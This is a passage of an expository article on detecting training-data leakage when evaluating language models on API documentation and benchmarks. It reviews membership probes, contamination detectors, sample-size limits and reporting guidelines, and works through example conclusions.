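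The researchers also moved the dividing date to see whether the real cutoff gave a different result from other dates. On single paragraphs, GPT-4o's AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.58 for dates before the cutoff and 0.635 for the cutoff. Some later dates gave higher values, which led them to discover the early drafts. An evaluator of API documentation could repeat this check with little extra work, because it needs no new answers from the model.

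#### Public and paywalled passages

GPT-4o appeared to recognise paywalled text better than public text, with an AUROC 0.18 higher (interval 0.02 to 0.38). But the public previews are mostly chapter introductions, where the most common three-word phrase is "in this chapter", and these may be harder to recognise than the body of a chapter.

To test this, Rosenblat and colleagues compared the last public passage in each chapter with the first paywalled one after it. The paywalled passages now did slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.80, but the difference was not significant. Results for the public fourth chapter didn't differ significantly from those for chapters three and five either. The paywall itself therefore probably explains little of the original gap.

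The revised paper makes weaker claims accordingly. The first version's abstract reported "strong recognition" of paywalled content by GPT-4o, while the revised one reports "patterns consistent with recognition" and calls the results preliminary. The revision describes the gap between public and paywalled text in this sample without treating it as evidence of the paywall's effect. It also notes that the text could have entered the training data innocently, for example through quotations on other websites or passages that users pasted into a chat. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, runs the company that publishes the books, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the test with more titles.

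### Old and new texts differ anyway

Many membership tests compare texts from before a cutoff with texts from after it, which can make their results badly misleading. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate "seen" from "unseen" texts without using any model, on eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests. On all eight, their simple methods did better than the best published test that used a model.

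WikiMIA is the clearest case of a dataset on which a successful test may have detected the age of an article rather than the model's memory of it. It contrasts Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 with articles from 2023 onwards. With the threshold set so that 5% of the newer articles were wrongly classed as seen in training, the best published test identified 43% of the older ones. Checking the text for dates identified 52%, and a classifier based on which words each article contained identified 95%.

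Using texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the problem but does not remove it. Research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from the files for a conference with a March deadline. For these two months, the blind method still did very slightly better than the best published test, though both were close to useless.

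API documentation probably has the same weakness. A reference page from 2026 is more likely to mention AI agents, and one from 2012 is more likely to offer replies in XML, an older data format. Many pages also contain dated version names. Before running a date-based probe, an evaluator can train a word-based classifier on 80% of the old and new pages and test it on the rest. Each provider's pages should all go into either the training set or the test set, because the classifier could otherwise learn the provider's style. When Das and colleagues separated authors this way on a dataset of books, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.80, still far above chance.

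If the classifier can tell old pages from new ones, the probe could be relying on the same differences. A useful control is to run the same probe on an older model that could have seen neither set. If the probe still separates the sets, the separation must come from the texts themselves.

DE-COP is less exposed to this flaw because it presents each passage alongside paraphrases on the same topic. But the newer originals could still be harder to pick out for reasons unrelated to training. For example, a book from 2024 may contain passages written with AI help, which would resemble the machine paraphrases more closely.

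### Leaked tests and failed reconstructions

In *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues examined how much leakage raises scores and whether probes can find it. They had reviewed 72 security papers that relied on language models and judged that 47 had definite or likely leakage in at least part of the work, though only ten of those 47 discussed it.

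One study measured the effect of leaked test data by training a small code model, CodeT5+, to recognise vulnerable functions in three public datasets. It then trained further copies with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test questions added to the training data. The F1 score rose almost linearly with the share leaked, and leaking 20% of the test raised it by 0.08 to 0.11.

One would expect a nearly straight line if the model gets leaked questions right and does no better on the others. If it gets 60% of unseen questions right, leaking a fifth of the test would raise its accuracy to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%. But the experiment probably overstates the effect of a web crawl picking up a page, because the model was trained ten times on the leaked questions and their answers.

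Evertz and colleagues then looked for leakage in seven existing models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used PrimeVul, one of the three datasets, which comes from well-known open-source projects. Each model received the project's name, the commit ID and the first half of a commit message, and had to reconstruct the whole message. No model reconstructed any of 100 messages, even when the researchers accepted a word overlap of 75%. A second test with the code of 100 functions had the same result.

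Evertz and colleagues call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely in this case, which goes too far. Zero successes in 100 random attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. More importantly, the benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a function is vulnerable, and a model could have memorised that a function had a known flaw without being able to reproduce its code.

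Two further checks provide less evidence than they seem to. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete notes, in case its chat training was suppressing what it remembered, but it still reproduced none of the notes they tested. If those notes were among the 1,000, the probe failed to detect text the model had been trained on. The researchers also searched the Common Crawl editions listed in the GPT-3 paper for web addresses related to the projects and found none. But GPT-3 came out in 2020, several years before most of the models tested, and model developers can collect code from GitHub without using Common Crawl.

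The paper's advice on comparing scores before and after a cutoff also seems to contain a mistake. The final version still says that a significant drop on later data "may indicate the absence of leakage". It should presumably say "presence", since a model that has memorised the earlier answers will do worse on later ones. Even then, a drop only suggests leakage, because the later items may be harder.

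### How reliable the detectors are

Published detectors often look excellent in their developers' own tests. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presented CoDeC, which compares the probability a model assigns to a text with and without another example from the same dataset in front of it. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the example usually raises the text's probability because it gives the model new information about the dataset. If the model has already learned the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt recall. CoDeC's score is the share of texts that become less probable when the example is added. Across 13 models, it separated datasets known to be in the training data from unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.999.

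An independent audit by Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found much lower reliability. Tests of CoDeC and two other detectors on 25 models gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60% (199 in an earlier version of the paper). In one set of tests, models trained on the Pile were checked against its training and test parts. CoDeC flagged every part as seen, so it was right in half of the 32 cases.

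The two sets of results are compatible because Zawalski and colleagues compared training data with datasets from other sources, while Zarzecki and colleagues tested for a distinction between two parts of the same source. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, since related material can also produce one. For an API, a high score might mean only that the model has seen many similar reference pages.

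The other two detectors failed for different reasons. LLM Dataset Inference combines several probability measures to test whether a model was trained on the suspect texts, using a set of unseen texts for comparison. It was right in 28 of the 32 Pile cases, where the two sets were closely matched. On OLMo 2, it wrongly identified parts of two benchmarks as training data, probably because the parts it compared differed in difficulty or style. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial texts to use in place of unseen ones. When its generator had 2,000 documents to learn from, the generated text was so unconvincing that the detector was right in only 12 of the 32 cases. With nearly all the available text, it was right in 23, but few APIs have even 2,000 pages of documentation.

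A detector can also find nothing because the test is too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of items needed to detect leakage 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

*m* ≈ (2.49 / (*a* × *e*))²

Here *a* is the share of items that the model has seen. The detector's strength, *e*, is the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. If *e* is 0.5, the test needs 25 items when the model has seen all of them, and about 620 when it has seen only a fifth. With 60 passages of documentation, the test could reliably detect leakage only if the model had seen almost two thirds of them.

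The formula is a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found that its recommended sample sizes were unreliable in all nine of their direct trials, and that simulating the planned test worked better. An evaluator also needs matched sets of seen and unseen texts to estimate the detector's strength, but there is usually no set that a commercial model is known to have seen.

Two papers from November 2026 report further limits. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* found that, in the cases it examined, individual documents from pretraining were harder to identify than those from post-training, perhaps because they appeared less often in training. API documentation from a web crawl falls into the harder group. *Uncovering the Tells* reports good results on open models but describes its audit of commercial models as exploratory, since nobody outside the companies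 can check the answers. It calls the audit unreliable for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replied in the voice of an assistant 93% of the time when given no context.

### Text that models seldom produce

A model may be able to quote documentation even if it doesn't do so in an ordinary conversation. Barmina and colleagues prompted their three models with either the first 50 tokens of a training document or a natural sentence that did not occur in the training data, then searched that data for matches with the output. The longest matching passage in each output averaged 25 to 32 tokens after a document opening, compared with 13 to 18 after a natural sentence.

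In three of the four combinations of model and training data, models given no prompt or one common word reproduced about as much text as they did when given the opening of a document, or more. Most of what they reproduced without an opening was text that appears many times in the training data, such as software licences, code and templates. A standard licence notice or authentication template is therefore not evidence that a model remembers one particular API's documentation.

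Even when the prompts were openings of documents from the training data, only 0.14% to 0.52% of the outputs were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document in full. Al-Kaswan and colleagues reported 47% for one code model, but they used specially chosen passages. A probe of an ordinary page will usually fail whether or not the model trained on it. If a probe succeeds on 0.5% of seen passages and never on unseen ones, a single failure lowers the odds that the model saw the passage by only 0.5%.

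### What a failed probe says about API facts

A failed text probe is weak evidence that a model doesn't remember the documentation's wording, and even weaker evidence that it doesn't remember the facts. A model that learned `rel_jjb` from a tutorial or a client library wouldn't be expected to recognise the sentence in the official documentation.

An experiment by Shihab and colleagues supports this distinction. They continued training a model of 160 million parameters with four copies of each item in a set of reading-comprehension questions and answers, then looked for traces in its behaviour. Exact copies left the strongest trace and paraphrases a weaker one. When they included only the answers, the apparent trace was a general change in the model, unrelated to the leaked items. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger models. But the result suggests that a text probe is least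 sensitive to the kind of exposure that matters most in an API test, where the training data may have described a parameter's name and purpose in many different wordings.

If a model cannot continue Datamuse's description of `rel_jjb` or pick it out from paraphrases, the evaluator should still test the fact itself by asking the closed-book question about the parameter. A consistently correct answer outweighs the failed text probes.

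## Judging and reporting a leakage check

The results of a leakage check can seem to conflict. For example, a model may be unable to quote any of an API's documentation but still name its oddest parameters. Most results also have more than one explanation, so the evaluator needs a further test whose outcome depends on which explanation is right.

### Patterns of results

| Result | What it supports | Rival explanation | Next test |
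|---|---|---|---|
| The newer model gains only on APIs that became public between the two cutoffs | It recalls some of their documentation | These APIs suit its guessing skills better than the comparison APIs do | Give the same items to an equally capable model with an earlier cutoff |
| The newer model gains about equally on all APIs, including ones that neither model could have seen | It guesses better or follows the answer format better | It saw the comparison APIs too, for example on a beta page | Search for earlier traces of the comparison APIs, and repeat the test with private or invented ones |
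| Both models score high on old APIs | Both recall the documentation | The names are easy to guess | Score the hard-to-guess items separately |
| Both models do well on public APIs but fail on control APIs | They relied on recall for the public ones | The control names are odder, or the models cannot do the task in this form | Repeat with the control documentation in the prompt, and check that both sets of names are equally hard to guess |
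| Many answers are stale | The models recall older documentation, or code based on it | The old name is also the conventional guess | Count only old names that are hard to guess |
| Text probes find nothing, but scores fall when the evaluator renames the API | The model remembers facts about the API without the wording | Strange names make the task harder even without any memory of the API | Rename a private API in the same way and compare the two falls |

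The test in the first row can be difficult to arrange. Anthropic's current models all have the same cutoff, so the equally capable model may have to come from another developer. That model's training will differ in other ways too, so several such models would be more convincing than one.

A model's score on a control API is a usable guess rate only if the model can do the task when given that API's documentation. Suppose a model scores 80% on a public API and 5% on an invented one. If it scores 95% on the invented API with the documentation in the prompt, it can do the task and previously lacked only the names. Provided that the two APIs are equally hard to guess, the recall formula then gives (0.80 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or 79%. If the model scores only 20% with the documentation, something else is holding it back, perhaps the answer format, and the 5% can't be used in the formula.

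An evaluator who counts only correct answers can miss leakage that shows up as outdated ones. Suppose a provider has replaced 100 unusual parameter names with equally unusual new ones, and a model gives the new name for 10 of them and the old name for 60. The model scores only 10%, but it has produced 70 names that it could hardly have guessed.

### Leakage in "threats to validity" sections

Software engineering papers usually have a "Threats to validity" section, which covers what could make the conclusions wrong. The arguments about leakage in these sections are often only a sentence or two long.

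A common argument is that a model cannot have memorised the answers if it does badly without help. In *SVA-ICL*, Gao, Chen and Zhang (2025) had DeepSeek-V2 rate the severity of known software vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical. The model gave the published rating 77.07% of the time when the prompt included four solved examples, chosen for their similarity to the case, and 44.21% of the time when it included none. The researchers conclude that the likelihood of leakage is "very low".

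The low score shows that the model doesn't readily produce the published rating from the code and description alone. About 46% of the vulnerabilities are rated high, so a program that always answered "high" would have scored slightly higher.

However, the model may have memorised ratings that it could not use without examples. Four examples, chosen at random rather than for their relevance to the vulnerability, raised its accuracy to 61.75%. They may have shown the model how the official scale works or helped it use knowledge it already had. Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation elsewhere in the paper, writing that the model's relevant knowledge is difficult to use without examples. If so, the score without examples is a poor measure of the model's knowledge, including any memorised ratings.

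They also ran a check on vulnerabilities from after July 2023, which they give as DeepSeek-V2's cutoff. Accuracy was 74.89%, close to the overall figure. But their source dataset was last updated in April 2024 and the model came out that May, so an exposure table would list these cases as uncertain.

The comparison with other systems is more worrying. SVA-ICL was at least 7.68 points more accurate than every competitor on the full test, but only 1.58 points more accurate than the best one on the recent cases, a classifier trained specifically for this task. The lead would shrink like this if DeepSeek-V2 had memorised some of the older ratings, but it could also shrink by chance. The paper gives neither a sample size nor an interval for the recent cases.

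Another argument is that the test uses obscure material. In *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) tested models on 88 operations from three business services: FreshService (support tickets), Dun & Bradstreet (company data) and Salesloft (support for sales teams). They say they reduced the risk of leakage "by using less common enterprise APIs".

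Rarity probably reduces recall, since models do much worse on rare functions in CloudAPIBench. But the researchers do not measure how rare these APIs are, and their paper links to public developer pages for all three services. An uncommon API can also have common parameter names that a model could easily guess, such as `per_page` in one of the test cases.

The design of the test is a better reason to think that memory mattered little. Each model received a description of the operation, including its parameter names, so it had less need to remember them. For FreshService, adding a sample input to each description raised the share of test cases that Mistral-Large completed without error from 11% to 76%, and reduced the share with an invented parameter name from 21% to 1%. A model that knew the API well should have needed the sample less, although this result covers only one model and one service.

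Leakage could still affect the paper's main purpose, which is to find out whether an API's description is good enough for a model to use. If a model fills a gap in the description from memory, the description will look better than it is. Bandlamudi and colleagues could test for this by renaming the parameters in both the description and the API.

The third approach is to admit that the model could have seen everything. In *Byam*, Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) used five models to repair Java programs that no longer compiled after a library update. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, fully repaired 28 of 103 programs (27%). The researchers compared the library versions' release dates with the models' cutoffs and report that every version came out before the cutoffs. They conclude there is a "potential risk of data leakage" and call for tests on newer versions.

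This is more useful than AdaptiveLog's claim of negligible leakage, which gave no dates. But the paper lists the cutoffs of two of the five models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3, as "Not Disclosed", so an exposure table would need another source for those dates or an entry of "uncertain".

The dates show that exposure was possible but not how many of the 28 repairs depended on it, and the paper's other results do not settle this. Adding a list of the changes between library versions to the basic prompt raised o3-mini's success rate only from 23% to 25%. The gain may have been small because the model had already memorised the changes, or because the compiler's error message, also in the prompt, sometimes listed the new options. In at least one case, the model does not seem to have recalled the right name. After an update removed the function `parseEnchantment()`, it tried `getEnchantment()`, a plausible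 name that does not exist in the new version.

Judging by Reyes and colleagues' results, o3-mini repairs about a quarter of such failures when the library version is older than the model. The success rate could be lower for versions newer than the model.

### What a report should contain

The most detailed published advice on reporting such studies comes from Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*. The 22 researchers last revised it on 11 June 2026. They divide their advice into requirements, marked "must", and recommendations, marked "should". It covers many kinds of study, so it is less specific about leakage than a leakage check needs to be:

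| Item in the report | Reason to include it | Status in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model versions and test dates | Developers can change a model without renaming it | Must |
| Search settings and other tools | A model that can search does not have to remember | Must |
| Exposure table, with a source for each date | Readers can check which models could have seen which details | Absent, though authors must discuss possible leakage |
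| Guess rates, and how the evaluator estimated them | A score of 60% could be mostly recall or mostly guesswork | Absent |
| Results for each API | An average can hide a few APIs that the model knows thoroughly | Absent, though authors should sort errors by type |
| Intervals | Small tests can produce large differences by chance | Should |
| The claim that survives if leakage is assumed | Users learn what they can rely on whatever the model has memorised | Absent, though authors must discuss how leakage affects the results |

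Baltes and colleagues also require researchers to publish their prompts. This matters for a leakage check because, according to research they cite, prompt format alone can change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. But publishing every question and answer would put the test into future training data. For new benchmarks, they recommend keeping some items private and adding canary strings, unique markers that researchers can later look for in a model's output. An evaluator can publish the prompt template and some items, and keep the rest for testing later models.

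Collecting test data after a model's cutoff and generating new test items are both suggested ways to avoid leakage, but neither helps with API documentation if the API details themselves were public before the cutoff.

Their recommendation to include an open model is more helpful, especially if its developer has published the training data. The evaluator can then search the data for each API and compare the model's scores on APIs that appear there with its scores on those that don't. This shows whether the check can detect leakage when it exists.

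Results for each API help readers interpret an average. In the earlier example, the newer model scored 72% on 40 APIs and would have scored about 56% without their documentation. It could have learned about a third of the details of every API, or all the details of 14 or 15 APIs and nothing about the others. A programmer who uses only one of these APIs would want to know which possibility is true.

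The evaluator assumes that the model memorised every detail marked "could have seen" or "uncertain", then checks what claim the remaining results still support. If no results remain, the evaluator can still report how well the model does on APIs it may have memorised, which is all that some users need to know.

Baltes and colleagues warn that when a paper lists generic threats, reviewers can't tell which ones apply. For example, "the models may have seen the test data" is too generic. A more useful sentence, to give an invented example, would be "GPT-6 Astra could have seen 31 of the 40 APIs, and its score on the other nine was 12 points lower". Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat missing version details as a minor problem in most cases, but say that a formulaic limitations section may justify a major revision.

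Current practice falls well short of this advice. A survey that Baltes and colleagues cite found that 82.5% of 572 code benchmarks did not address contamination. Another study they cite looked at 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five papers' results were fully reproduced.

### Two conclusions from the same result

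Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a newer model is better than an older one at working out unfamiliar APIs, and gets the scores from the earlier example. On 40 APIs that only the newer model could have seen, the older model scores 45% and the newer one 72%. On 40 similar APIs that neither could have seen, they score 44% and 55%. An overclaiming conclusion might be:

> The newer model memorised the documentation of the 40 APIs published after the older model's cutoff, which raised its score from 45% to 72%. Its apparent progress comes from leakage, and it is no better than the older model at working out unfamiliar APIs.

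A sound conclusion might be:

The newer model outscored the older one by 27 points on APIs that only it could have seen and by 11 points (95% interval 2 to 20) on APIs that neither could have seen. The 16-point difference between these gains (95% interval 3 to 29) suggests that exposure to the documentation helped the newer model, assuming its guessing improved equally on both sets. These results come from closed-book questions about public web APIs and may not apply to other tasks.

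The first conclusion is wrong to attribute the whole 27-point gain to memory and to state that the newer model is no better at unfamiliar APIs, because the model also gained 11 points on APIs it could not have memorised. The details it remembered also need not have come from the documentation, since tutorials and client libraries could contain the same ones. A developer could overclaim in the opposite direction by advertising all 27 points as an improvement in skill.

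The second conclusion states the assumption behind the 16-point estimate, so a reader knows what could overturn it. If a later test showed that an equally capable model with an earlier cutoff also gained 16 points more on the first set of APIs than on the second, the evaluator would have to withdraw the suggestion that exposure helped the newer model. The 11-point gain would stand, because it comes only from APIs that neither of the original models could have seen.
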